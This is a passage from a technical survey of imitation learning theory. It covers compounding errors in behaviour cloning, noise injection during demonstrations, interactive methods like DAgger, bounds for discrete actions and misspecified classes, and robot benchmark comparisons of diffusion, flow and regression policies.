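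### Demonstrations that fill a region

Theorem 4 assumes that the data come from undisturbed runs of the expert. If the demonstrations contain more variety, even plain cloning can be safe. Xia and colleagues prove this for a linear system with a linear expert that stabilises it. If the expert's states vary in every direction, any linear clone with a small enough cloning error also stabilises the system.

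This is because variation in a direction reveals the expert's slope in that direction. Suppose one coordinate of the state typically varies by 0.1 in the demonstrations, independently of the others, and the clone's actions are typically off by 0.001. The clone's slope along that coordinate can then be wrong by at most about 0.01. If the coordinate never varies, as with p in the challenging pair, the clone's slope along it can be anything.

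Theorem 5 of Simchowitz and colleagues extends this idea to nonlinear systems. It requires the expert's states at each step after the first to be well-spread, meaning they have a probability density with two properties. Inside some convex region, the logarithm of the density changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, so the density has no sharp peaks or holes. The probability that a state lies outside this region, or within distance r of its edge, is at most δ.

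Suppose also that the expert and the imitator are deterministic, Lipschitz and M-smooth, with actions of size at most B, and that the expert stabilises the system with constants C and ρ. The system need not be stable without the expert. If the expert-distribution error is below both r and 1/Λ, the execution error is at most

(8 + 16B² + 16M²) · d² · H · C²/(1 − ρ)² · (expert-distribution error + √δ)

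The proof has three steps:

1. Because the density changes slowly, shifting the demonstrated states by a small random amount hardly changes their distribution. An imitator that is accurate on the demonstrated states is therefore also accurate, on average, on slightly shifted ones.
2. Because both policies are smooth, a small average error in a neighbourhood implies a small error everywhere in it.
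3. The imitator therefore agrees with the expert throughout a tube around the expert's path, and the expert's stability keeps the imitator inside the tube.

The bound grows only linearly with H, but the constant is large. With ten coordinates, H = 1,000, ρ = 0.9 and B, M and C equal to 1, the factor in front of the bracket is 400 million. More data also does not remove the √δ term, which depends on where the expert goes.

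The larger problem is that good experts rarely produce well-spread data. An expert that halves every deviation at each step shrinks an initial spread of 1 to about one millionth within 20 steps. The density then has a sharp peak, so the theorem applies only if the expert-distribution error is also below roughly one millionth. In the family behind Theorem 4, the spread vanishes after a single step. Simchowitz and colleagues note that it should be enough for the states to be well-spread when pooled over all steps, which makes better use of random starting positions. Random noise in the actions can also create the spread if the actions can move the state in every direction.

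### Adding noise to the expert's actions

Researchers had used noise for this purpose well before these theorems. In DART, which Michael Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, the computer disturbs the expert's actions during the demonstrations so the recordings show how the expert recovers. DART shapes the noise to resemble the current imitator's errors, so it must alternate between training and collecting data. DAgger also needs several rounds, but it sends the imitator itself into unfamiliar states.

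Zhang and colleagues show that a simpler procedure with one round of collection is enough:

1. Record some of the demonstrations, for instance half, in the ordinary way.
2. In the others, let the expert choose an action π\*(x) at each step, but execute π\*(x) + σz, where z is a random vector of length at most 1 and σ sets the size of the noise.
3. In both cases, record the state and the expert's intended action π\*(x), without the noise.
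4. Train the imitator on all the recordings together by ordinary cloning.

The learner remains non-interactive, but Theorem 4 does not apply, because the demonstrations no longer come from undisturbed expert runs.

In the hard family from Theorem 4, no number of noiseless demonstrations would reveal the rotations, but 64 noisy demonstrations are enough to recover all of them, provided that the noise is small enough to keep the state inside the right regions. A small disturbance gives x a nonzero value at the next step, and the expert's response shows what the rotation does to that value. Every noisy run therefore supplies one example for each step. A rotation in 64 dimensions is a linear map, so 64 independent examples determine it.

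### Why the noise reaches the right directions

To stay near the expert's path, an imitator has to match the expert's actions in a tube around that path. Suppose the system under the expert's control has C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, and the imitator's action is off by at most 0.1r everywhere within distance r of the path. The effects of its errors then add up to at most 0.1r × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = r, so the imitator never leaves the tube. The permitted error shrinks in proportion to r, so a narrow tube requires the imitator to match the expert's slopes as well as its actions on the path.

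Matching the slopes in every direction would require noise in every direction, which is often impossible. Zhang and colleagues found that it is also unnecessary. Close to the expert's path, a small deviation δx approximately follows the linearised system

δx(t+1) = (A(t) + B(t)K(t)) · δx(t) + B(t) · δu(t)

Here A and B describe how the next state responds to small changes in the state and the action, K is the slope of the expert's policy, and δu is any disturbance of the action, such as the noise injected during a demonstration or the imitator's own error when it acts. Both affect the state through B and then spread in the same way, so the noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where the imitator's errors would accumulate most.

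The table shows this for three coordinates of a hypothetical system under the expert's control. The middle column gives the typical displacement after many steps of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the displacement caused by a constant action error of 1.

| Coordinate | Displacement from noise | Displacement from a constant error |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 90% of a deviation each step | 2.3 | 10 |
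| Keeps 10% of a deviation each step | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Keeps 90%, but actions cannot affect it | 0 | 0 |

The demonstrations contain the most information about the first coordinate, where mistakes matter most. They contain no information about the third, but the imitator's mistakes never affect it.

In a smooth nonlinear system, a deviation of size r can spread to directions that the actions don't directly affect, but the deviation in those directions is only of order r². If r is 0.01, it is of order 0.0001, and a Lipschitz policy cannot react strongly to a deviation that small.

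Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues turns this argument into a guarantee. The dynamics, the expert and the imitator must be smooth, the policies must be Lipschitz, and the expert must stabilise the system. If half the trajectories are clean and σ is below a limit that depends on the smoothness and stability constants, then

squared trajectory error ≤ constant · (H/σ²) · squared error on the mixed demonstrations

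where the constant does not depend on H. Exponential growth has become linear growth, even for systems that are unstable without the expert.

The factor 1/σ² favours strong noise, since it is 4 for σ = 0.5 but 400 for σ = 0.05. If the imitator's errors are spread fairly evenly, with no rare extreme ones, the dependence on H is weaker still. The main term is the error on the clean trajectories multiplied by a constant that does not grow with H. The noisy trajectories add a term of order H/σ⁴ times the square of their error, and this term soon becomes negligible as the dataset grows. A learner may therefore need only a certain number of noisy demonstrations, after which additional clean ones are as useful as additional noisy ones.

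### Why noisy trajectories alone fall short

Clean demonstrations can be useful even though noisy ones contain more information, because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system. For instance, if a coordinate responds to the square of a disturbance, positive and negative noise push it the same way. If an imitator is trained only on noisy runs, its training data may then never include the states it will reach once the noise is gone.

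Zhang and colleagues prove that this can cause an error that more data won't remove. For every noise size σ and smoothness limit M, they construct two M-smooth experts that a single clean trajectory would tell apart. From n noisy trajectories, every learner ends up with a squared trajectory error of at least the order of

M² · σ⁴

with probability at least 1 − n · e^(−√m), where m is the number of action coordinates. With m = 100 and n = 1,000, this probability is about 95%. With six action coordinates, the formula guarantees nothing once there are 12 trajectories, so the result mainly concerns machines with many actuators.

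Someone who used only noisy data would have to keep σ small to limit the drift, but small noise reveals little about the expert's slopes. For noisy data alone, Zhang and colleagues obtain an upper bound whose main part has the form

(squared error on the demonstrations)/σ² + σ²

apart from constants and a factor of H. If the squared error on the demonstrations is one in a million, the best choice of σ brings this sum down to about 0.002. When half the trajectories are clean, the σ² term disappears. With σ = 0.5, only four in a million remains.

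Recording the intended action is just as important. If the dataset contains the executed action instead, the imitator's labels are wrong by up to σ at every step. Reinforcement learning theorists often recommend a noisy policy because it tries a wider range of actions, but here the noise only needs to produce a wider range of states.

### Tests on simulated runners

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and Humanoid, a walking figure with arms and legs. They used a previously trained policy as the expert and compared ordinary cloning, noise injection, DAgger and DART.

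On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise improved the imitator substantially and brought it level with DAgger and DART, even though noise injection collected all its data before training began. At σ = 1, the noise changed each of the six action coordinates by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Imitators trained on the intended actions benefited from this much noise, while those trained on the executed actions failed badly. Up to a limit, larger noise generally worked better, as the factor 1/σ² predicts.

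In another HalfCheetah experiment, Zhang and colleagues fixed σ at 0.5 and varied the share of clean trajectories. Mixing clean and noisy trajectories helped, but the exact share made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. This agrees with the refined bound, in which the noisy trajectories matter less as data accumulate. Simple action chunking did very badly on the same task, where the body is unstable without feedback.

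On Humanoid, noise injection reliably improved the imitator, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. DAgger collects data wherever the imitator goes, and an early imitator that falls over produces many states that a competent one would never visit. DART can put too much of its noise in a few directions. The Humanoid comparison has no error bars, so the exact ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

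These results show that a learner can avoid severe compounding on such tasks without repeated interaction. Interaction may still help, but Zhang and colleagues leave its additional benefit to future work. The main plasma comparison doesn't isolate that benefit either, because it includes no clone trained on noisy expert runs. DAgger's advantage there may come from the interaction or simply from the greater variety of states.

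### Noise with a human demonstrator

The simulated experts could compute the right action in any state, instantly and without tiring. If a person steered a robot by remote control, the noise would make the robot not quite follow the commands, and the person would have to keep correcting it for much of the session. This is easier than DAgger in one respect, because the person stays in control throughout and never has to label states that a faulty imitator has reached.

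The theorem, however, assumes that the expert chose each recorded action in response to the current state. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react, or ten steps at fifty steps a second, so a recording may pair the latest disturbance with an action the person chose before noticing it. Slowly varying noise would give people more time to respond, but Zhang and colleagues' guarantee assumes independent noise at every step.

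How dangerous the noise is depends on how well the expert recovers. If the expert stabilises the system with constants C and ρ, noise of size σ can move the state by at most

C · σ/(1 − ρ)

With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, that is ten times the noise. If a robot would hit something five centimetres from its intended path, and each unit of action moves it one unit of distance, σ must stay below half a centimetre. A slower or less skilled operator has a larger ρ, so needs a wider margin.

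Some tasks, such as opening the condiment cup, have almost no margin for error, and noise large enough to be informative could ruin the demonstration. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work. The guarantee also requires smooth dynamics, but the forces on a gripper change abruptly when it touches an object.

Deliberately disturbing the actions of a car in traffic or a robot next to a person could injure someone, even if the operator recovers well on average. In a fusion reactor, small disturbances can grow quickly and end the plasma's confinement, so injecting noise or running a half-trained imitator is safe only in simulation. The resulting policy is then only as good as the simulator.

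## Discrete actions: where the training method changes the outcome

In many imitation problems the expert chooses from a finite list of actions. A video game player presses one of a few buttons, and a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. An imitator either picks the same action as the expert or a different one, so it can't be wrong by just 0.001. The exponential bound for continuous actions relies on such tiny deviations growing, so it does not apply here. The total reward lost depends on how often the imitator makes a mistake and how much reward each mistake loses.

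### One mistake can cost the rest of the task

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded this damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the expert is deterministic, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the imitator picks wrong actions at an average rate of ε per step on the expert's runs. At worst, a mistake loses all the reward from that step onward, which is at most H. Over the whole task the chances of a mistake add up to Hε, so the execution error is at most

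H · Hε = H²ε

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the imitator can lose 10 points out of 100. If the task is twice as long, the imitator can lose four times as much.

Ross and Bagnell also described a problem on which a policy with error rate ε really does lose this much. But that was one bad policy, and cloning makes no error at all on their problem after a single demonstration. Nived Rajaraman and colleagues pointed this out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, and then proved a bound that holds for every learner. With S states and n demonstrations, each non-interactive learner has some problem on which its expected execution error is at least of the order of

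min(H, S · H²/n)

Their hard problem contains one bad state that gives no reward and nobody can leave. In every other state, the expert's action earns a reward and leads to a freshly drawn state, while any other action leads to the bad state. The expert may follow a different rule at each time step, so knowing its action in a state at step 3 doesn't help predict its action in that state at step 7.

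One example has ten rare states that each come up with probability 0.001, one common state, two actions and 999 demonstrations. At any given step, each rare state is missing from the demonstrations with probability 0.37. If the imitator lands in a missing state, it has to guess and is wrong half the time, so its chance of a fatal mistake is about 0.18% per step. On average, it loses about 9 points out of 100 over 100 steps and about 33 out of 200 over 200 steps. More demonstrations reduce these losses, but for any number of demonstrations the adversary can choose states rare enough that some are still missing.

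The same bound holds for a learner that acts in the environment for n runs and asks the expert for advice. If it chooses a wrong action itself, it enters the bad state and learns nothing more in that run. Its best option is to follow the expert throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration. DAgger therefore cannot beat cloning on this problem, although a single question to the expert would have been enough on the challenging pair.

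For deterministic experts, cloning matches the lower bound up to a constant, so no other non-interactive method can do much better in the worst case unless it knows the dynamics. Rajaraman and colleagues propose MIMIC-MD, which copies the expert in every state found in one half of the demonstrations. In the remaining states, it uses the known dynamics to choose actions that make the imitator visit states about as often as the expert does in the other half. This reduces the worst-case error to the order of S · H^1.5/n, a tenfold improvement for H = 100. Maximum likelihood cannot use this knowledge, because all policies that agree with the recorded actions have the same likelihood.

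### Counting runs instead of steps

The quadratic growth looks like a basic feature of cloning, but much of it disappears under a different analysis. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that the policy class Π is finite and contains the expert, in which case the problem is called realisable. They also assume that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. If the expert is deterministic, cloning with the logarithmic loss then has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an execution error of at most

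8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The horizon does not appear in this bound. With R = 1, a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14 whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The imitator can lose reward only in runs where it disagrees with the expert at least once. If that happens in 2% of runs, it loses at most 2% of R. Until their first disagreement, the two are in the same states and take the same actions, so this share is the same whether we measure it on the expert's runs or the imitator's. The calculation therefore doesn't need a separate term for the usual shift from familiar to unfamiliar states.

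Demonstrations are good at exposing such disagreements. A deterministic policy that disagrees with the expert in 2% of runs has only a 0.98^1000 chance, or about two in a billion, of matching all of 1,000 demonstrations. Even among a million such policies, the chance that any of them matches all the demonstrations is below 0.2%. The older analysis started from the error rate per step, which doesn't show how many runs contain a mistake. An average rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean one mistake in every run, or 100 mistakes in one run out of 100. The first case would do far more damage, but the demonstrations would reveal it immediately.

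The logarithmic loss extends this reasoning to policies that randomise. The loss for each recorded action is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to that action. The total loss is smallest for the policy that makes the recorded runs, taken as wholes, most probable. If the expert also randomises and the reward at each step can be as high as 1, the guarantee weakens to H · √(log|Π|/n), the same rate as for quantised actions. Foster, Block and Misra show that interaction cannot improve on this rate in general.

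### Where the quadratic growth went

At first sight this contradicts the lower bound of order S · H²/n. The two results agree once we count the policies in the class. With A actions and a single rule for all time steps, there are A^S deterministic policies, so log|Π| is S · log A. With a separate rule for every step it is H times as large. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H, and the guarantee is of the order of

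- H · S · log A/n with one rule for all steps
- H² · S · log A/n with a separate rule for each step

The extra factor of H comes from learning H rules instead of one. If the expert in the example with ten rare states used the same rule at every step, the 999 demonstrations of 100 steps would show each rare state about 100 times, and the chance of any given one never appearing would be less than one in 10^43. Neural networks usually apply the same weights at every step, so they are closer to this easier case.

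Interaction helps when the rules are separate and mistakes can be repaired. Let μ be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. A version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss has a guarantee with μ in place of R. If μ is 1, the guarantee for separate rules grows linearly in H instead of quadratically. In the problem with the inescapable bad state, μ is H, so interaction does not help.

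With one shared rule, interaction has no general advantage, even when mistakes are repairable. Foster, Block and Misra construct a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1 on which every learner, interactive or not, loses at least on the order of H/n. Interaction still makes some problems much easier. For example, the expert's advice in a state it never visits may reveal which candidate policy it is using. A learner that deliberately goes to that state identifies the expert within a few runs. DAgger gains nothing from such a state because it does not deliberately visit it.

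In experiments with rewards rescaled to the same total at every horizon, longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap between expert and imitator on the Atari game BeamRider or on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. The gap did grow on a third task, in which the imitator had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. A measure of the complexity of the expert's network grew too, which fits the explanation that the gap depends on the size of the policy class. The Walker2d result shows that errors need not compound on a particular robot, but the theorem does not explain why, because Walker2d has continuous actions.

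### A close match is not an exact match

In the argument about runs, any action that differs from the expert's counts as a mistake, however small the difference. This makes the guarantee empty when actions are continuous and the expert is deterministic. In the lower bound for smooth policies, a learner can estimate the unknown function g ever more closely, but two different smooth functions usually agree only on a set of inputs with probability zero. The imitator therefore disagrees with the expert in practically every run, even after a billion demonstrations, and the guarantee only limits its loss to at most R.

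The same problem arises if a long finite list replaces the smooth functions. The list may contain a function within 0.001 of g, but it will almost never contain g itself. A class that lacks the expert is called misspecified. On the exact-match measure, the closest function in such a class is as bad as the most distant one. Whether an error of 0.001 is harmless depends on the dynamics, which this measure does not take into account.

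If the expert randomises, however, the argument does carry over to continuous actions. Suppose the expert adds bell-shaped noise of width σ to its actions, the imitator adds the same kind of noise, and their average actions differ by d on the expert's runs. A standard calculation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two distributions apart, bounds the execution error by

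R · d · √H/(2σ)

For d = 0.001, σ = 0.1 and H = 1,000, the bound is 16% of R. It does not require a stable system, because the expert's own runs already contain deviations a hundred times larger than the imitator's errors. With σ = 0.001, the bound exceeds R and is useless.

### Same class, same recordings, different results

Misspecification is common in practice. A small network may have to copy a large one, or a robot may have to copy a person who can see or feel things that its sensors miss. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close a learner can come to the best policy in such a class. They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's runs and the expert's:

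D² = Σ over all runs ( √P(run) − √Q(run) )²

P and Q are the probabilities of a run under the two policies. D² is 0 if the policies behave identically and 2 if they never produce the same run. A learner has approximation factor C if, with enough data, its D² is at most C times the smallest D² of any policy in the class.

A small example shows how cloning can miss the best policy. The expert plays action 0 throughout in 99% of its runs and action 1 throughout in the other 1%. The imitator has no memory, so each policy in its class plays action 1 with the same probability q at every step. The best choice is q = 0, which reproduces 99% of the expert's runs and has a D² of 0.01. But cloning minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is infinite at q = 0 because that policy gives the action-1 runs zero probability. Cloning therefore sets q to 0.01, the share of 1s in the data.

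| H | Runs in which the imitator always plays 0 | D² | Relative to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.11 | 11 times |
| 100 | 37% | 0.80 | 79 times |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.99 | 198 times |

More demonstrations do not change these figures, since the share of 1s stays at 1%. In this case, a learner could easily fix the problem by picking the most frequent action at each step, which gives q = 0. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that fits the policy one step at a time, which they call next-token prediction, has an approximation factor of at least order H on some problem. Their result also covers some interactive methods.

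That theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the best policy in its construction has a D² of only 2^(−H). For H = 30 that is about one in a billion, so even thirty times as much would be negligible. The paper leaves a stronger construction as an open question. The evidence is better for the logarithmic loss specifically, because its D² can grow in proportion to H until it is of order 1, as in the table.

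An estimator that compares whole runs avoids this growth. The ρ-estimator, which Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and Mathieu Sart developed in statistics, compares each candidate policy with every other. On each recorded run, it scores the pair between −1 and 1 according to which policy makes the run more probable. It then returns the candidate with the best average score in its worst comparison. The odd runs in the example make up 1% of the data and can move the average score by at most 0.01, so the estimator picks a q at or near zero. The approximation factor is a constant, whatever the horizon, and the learner needs neither interaction nor knowledge of the dynamics.

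The ρ-estimator is hard to compute because it has to search over pairs of policies, with scores that depend on products of H probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues study autoregressive linear models, in which each token's probability depends on a weighted sum of known features. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm for these models can achieve a constant factor, or even one that grows like log H, if learning parities with noise is hard. In that problem, a learner must find a hidden set of bits from examples labeled by whether the sum of those bits is odd or even, when some labels are wrong. A factor such as √H remains possible.

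Cryptographers have long assumed that the parity problem is hard, but nobody has proved it, and such assumptions can turn out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis, on which many other hardness results depended, was refuted in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The parity assumption is a different one, but the imitation result also holds only if its assumption is true.

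Between the two extremes, a learner can trade computing time for accuracy. If there are only two tokens, it can apply a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each block of K steps. This gives a factor of order H/K. On a task of H = 1,000 steps, blocks of ten steps would reduce the factor from order 1,000 to order 100. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K but rises very steeply as K grows.

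### When the learner knows values but not the policy

An expert's behaviour can be complicated even when its goals are simple. If several routes are equally good, the expert may choose between them by an arbitrary habit that a small model cannot represent. The model might still be able to represent the expert's value function. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (July 2026) proved in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that being able to represent the value function is enough for an interactive learner but not for one that has only demonstrations.

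The lower bound needs only two steps and two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. For every non-interactive learner, there is a problem with X states on which the learner needs at least X/ε demonstrations to come within ε of the expert, up to constant factors. This holds for any form of policy. With a million states and ε = 0.1, the bound is on the order of ten million demonstrations. On the same problems, an interactive learner needs to query the expert only once, in a state the expert never visits.

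A second theorem concerns learners that must compute their policy from the candidate values, for instance by giving high-valued actions high probability. On some three-state problems, such a learner falls short of the expert by at least 0.25 even with unlimited demonstrations. It must treat actions of equal value alike, while the expert uses only some of them, so the learner often reaches states where the demonstrations don't show what to do. The policy class causes this failure, since the problems have a fixed starting state and no randomness, and a learner that could copy the recorded path would succeed after one demonstration.

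The interactive algorithm, OVI, learns the policy for one time step at a time:

1. It runs the policy learned so far to reach step h and asks the expert what to do in the states it finds there.
2. It looks for the candidate value function that makes the expert's actions look most superior to its own.
3. It shifts its policy toward actions that this function rates highly, and repeats the search.

If no candidate makes the expert look much better any more, neither does the correct one. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and does not depend on the number of states. The guarantee is still far from practical. For H = 100, a total reward of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, it requires on the order of 10^14 questions, and a variant requires about 10^8.

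Moulin and colleagues' earlier algorithm, SPOIL, avoids interaction by assuming that the learner can represent the values of every policy it generates. Representing only the reward is too little even with interaction, since a reward does not tell the learner which actions lead to it. For tasks of more than one step, the results are:

| The learner can represent | Demonstrations only | With interaction |
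|---|---|---|
| The reward | not enough | not enough |
| The expert's value function | not enough | enough |
| The expert's policy | enough | enough |

"Enough" means that the amount of data needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of candidates and polynomially with the other quantities.

Viano and colleagues also tested a simplified OVI on four standard control tasks. The expert's network had two layers of 64 units, and the imitators' networks had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the networks got smaller, while OVI still performed well with two. Since DAgger also queries the expert, interaction alone does not explain the difference. The learner also has to stop copying details that don't affect the reward.

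### Students that cannot give the expert's answers

A month earlier, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, had found an advantage of interaction that does not depend on long tasks. They study language models that learn from a stronger model. In supervised fine-tuning, the student clones the expert's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers, and the expert supplies the probability it assigns to each one. They treat a complete answer as one action, so H = 1 and errors cannot compound.

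In their hard case, each prompt has three possible answers. Answer 1 is always correct, and so is either answer 2 or answer 3, depending on the prompt. The student is unable to give answer 1. The expert gives it almost every time and gives the other correct answer with probability 1/C. Some student policy is perfect, and so is the expert, but the demonstrations rarely contain anything the student can use. Every learner that sees only demonstrations falls short, on some problem of this kind, by at least the order of

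min(1, C · log|Π|/n)

Suppose there are 20 equally common prompts and C = 1,000. After 20,000 demonstrations, the student has not seen a usable answer for about 37% of the prompts. It has to guess on those and gets about 18% of all prompts wrong. If it can instead propose answer 2 and ask for the expert's probability of giving that answer, the reply is either 0.001 or 0, so one question per prompt is enough.

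Interaction helps here because of the kind of feedback the expert gives. Asking the expert for more sample answers would not help, because they would look just like the demonstrations. If the demonstrations listed the expert's probabilities for all three answers, the student would not need to interact.

Interaction does not guarantee a good result either. In another example from the same paper, an answer is a point (x, y) in the plane and is correct if y is not negative. The expert's answers scatter around (−2, 2). One student can move its centre only along x = 0. Distillation brings it to (0, 2), where it is right 97.7% of the time. Another student can move only along the diagonal x = y. Distillation brings it to (0, 0), where it is right half the time. Moving further up the diagonal would make it right more often, but would also take it further from the expert's x-coordinate, which does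 not affect correctness. The guarantee for distillation therefore requires that, among the policies the student can represent, the expert's other preferences do not outweigh the reward.

The experiments suggest that realisability matters. For each of three sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems, Zhang, Gai and colleagues created an expert by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own starting model, so the student could certainly represent it. Fine-tuning on that expert's answers matched its accuracy, and distillation brought no gain in accuracy or speed. When the student instead learned from a much stronger model on one of the datasets, fine-tuning left it well below its teacher. They did not train a student on the stronger model by distillation, so the experiment does not show how much interaction would have helped.

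### Class, data or algorithm

We can find the source of a limit by asking what would remove it. The limit comes from the algorithm if another learner avoids it with the same policy class and the same recordings. It comes from the data if every learner fails but one more piece of information would help. It comes from the policy class if allowing a different set of policies would help. Some limits have more than one remedy.

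| Limit | Source | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| H² growth for deterministic experts | Class and data | One rule for all steps, or interaction if mistakes are repairable |
| Factor of order H for log-loss cloning in a misspecified class | Algorithm | Comparing whole runs, at a high computing cost |
| Dependence on the number of states when only the expert's values are known | Data | Questions in states the expert does not visit |
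| Permanent shortfall of policies computed from values | Class and data | Permission to copy recorded actions, or interaction |
| Rare usable answers for a weaker student | Class and data | A more capable student, or the expert's probabilities for the student's answers |

Changing the algorithm is enough only in the second row. In a misspecified discrete problem, the demonstrations can contain enough information to find a nearly optimal policy, but step-by-step training fails to use it. Changing the algorithm cannot overcome the bound for smooth policies on stable systems, because the demonstrations there do not contain the missing information.

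## Experiments on a constructed system and on robot benchmarks

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the system from their lower bound for smooth policies. A cloned policy did worse on it than random actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues used a state with four coordinates, and the true system was always system 1 of the challenging pair, run with its own expert. They set the parameter μ to 1/8 so that errors would grow slowly enough to plot longer runs. The unknown function g was a small network with random weights. The clone was a four-layer network of similar design, which should have made the expert easy to represent. They trained it on 8,192 noiseless demonstrations, then ran each policy 80 times, for up to 32 steps, and recorded the largest size of p, which the expert keeps at zero.

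As training went on, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but p deviated further when the clone acted alone. A diffusion policy that executed one action at a time did better than the clone, and diffusion policies that executed chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Taking random actions or no action did better than every learned policy. Both made larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, because the system is stable when left alone.

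The challenging pair suggests why the clone got worse with training. While the network's outputs are still close to zero, they barely change the stable system. As the network learns to copy the expert, it removes the link that restrains p, which can then grow by 12.5% a step at μ = 1/8, or about 43-fold in 32 steps. Random actions avoid this only because they don't depend on what the expert does. The cost measure also favours them because it includes only p, and not how badly a policy copies everything else.

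A test on a system built to be hard can show that ordinary training runs into the problem. The theorem alone does not establish this, since a clone might have happened to extrapolate the way expert 1 does and so done well on system 1. The test can't show how common such systems are among robots. It also included no inverse or offline reinforcement learning, so it did not test the theorem's most striking implication, that changing the training method does not help.

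The diffusion result is consistent with the theory. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound for smooth policies whose noise may depend on the state. Errors still grow exponentially, but only up to a level that falls with more demonstrations, and large errors may occur in only a small share of runs. A diffusion policy should therefore do better than a clone but could still make large errors. However, the diffusion policy also had a different network and a tenth of the clone's initial learning rate, so its noise may not fully explain its advantage.

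The chunks helped even though they were far shorter than the guarantee requires. Left alone, system 1 shrinks disturbances by a factor of about 0.94 per step in the long run. At that rate, the earlier formula requires about 80 actions per chunk, even with L = C = 1. But a 32-step run contains only four eight-action chunks, too few to tell whether the error would have kept growing in a longer task.

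Zhang and colleagues, who proved that guarantee, repeated the simulation with six coordinates, 100 demonstrations and chunks of up to 16 actions. Every network fitted the demonstrations with a training error of at most one in a million. Errors still compounded when the policy observed the state at every step, but executing actions in chunks curbed them. The guarantee requires the chunks to resemble runs of a stable simulated system, but here chunking worked with ordinary training, which did not enforce that requirement.

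### Predicting a long chunk or executing one

On robot benchmarks, a gain from chunking could come from executing several actions without new observations between them, as the stability guarantee requires. It could also come just from predicting several actions, which may teach a network more about the task.

Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects on Tool Hang, a task in the simulated benchmark Robomimic in which an arm has to fit a hook into a stand and hang a tool on it. To exclude the quirks of human demonstrators, they generated the demonstrations with a flow policy trained on human data. A flow policy, which is closely related to a diffusion policy, starts from random numbers and repeatedly moves them in a direction given by a network until they form an action. The researchers fixed the starting numbers at zero, ran the policy, and used its successful runs as demonstrations.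 The resulting expert was deterministic and Markovian, and the imitators could see the full state.

Zhang and colleagues tested imitators that predicted between 4 and 32 actions at a time. They varied how many of those actions each imitator executed before the next observation, from one to the whole chunk. Longer predictions helped a little with 100 demonstrations, and less clearly with 50. Executing a few more actions at a time greatly raised the success rate, whatever the length of the prediction. Success fell again when the chunks became very long. At twenty steps a second, executing a chunk of 32 actions leaves the arm without feedback for 1.6 seconds.

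This benchmark result is the closest to the theorem's setting, because the expert has no memory, never hesitates and always takes the same action in the same state. The test also keeps training constant, because it compares different ways of running one trained network. Still, it shows only that executing chunks helps with such an expert, and stability is one of several possible reasons.

### Diffusion and flow policies against plain regression

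Chi and colleagues had justified diffusion policies by pointing to tasks that people do in more than one way. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) examined this and other explanations of why these policies work well, using 28 benchmarks. Simchowitz and Pfrommer, who had worked on the lower bound, were coauthors. The tasks came from widely used collections, including Robomimic, Meta-World, Adroit and LIBERO. Depending on the task, the policies observed states, camera images, three-dimensional point clouds, or images with language instructions.

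Earlier comparisons often compared a diffusion policy that used a modern network with a regression policy that used an older one. A regression policy outputs a single answer, usually a whole chunk, and learns by minimizing the squared difference between its output and the expert's actions. Pan and colleagues gave both kinds of policy identical networks. They turned a flow policy into a regression policy by setting its noise and time inputs to zero and training it to output the action directly. They tried three network designs with three training runs each, and also fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model.

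With the networks matched, regression performed about as well as flow on most tasks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful, mainly tasks that demand high precision, such as Tool Hang and the two-arm task Transport. The type of observation made no consistent difference. The choice of network mattered more than the choice between flow and regression, and chunk length also had a large effect.

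Three tests suggest that the remaining advantage of flow does not come from representing several distinct ways of doing a task:

- At ambiguous states, repeated samples from a flow policy formed one cluster. In the T-shaped block task, with the block placed so that left and right were equally good, every sampled path went to the same side.
- Averaging 64 sampled actions barely reduced success. On the T-shaped block it fell from 97% to 95%, and on Tool Hang from 80% to 76%. Fixing the starting noise at zero cost nothing on the first task and two points on the second.
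- Flow still won on Tool Hang when the demonstrations came from a deterministic policy, by 72% to 64%.

If a policy had learned to go either left or right, averaging its samples should have sent the robot straight into the block. Pan and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations are too sparse to produce this problem. An observation consists of many numbers, so the data rarely contain two nearly identical observations with conflicting actions. A policy can then learn to go left in one state and right in a slightly different one. On a simulated kitchen task where the expert completes the subtasks in varying orders, regression policies produced about as much variety as flow policies.

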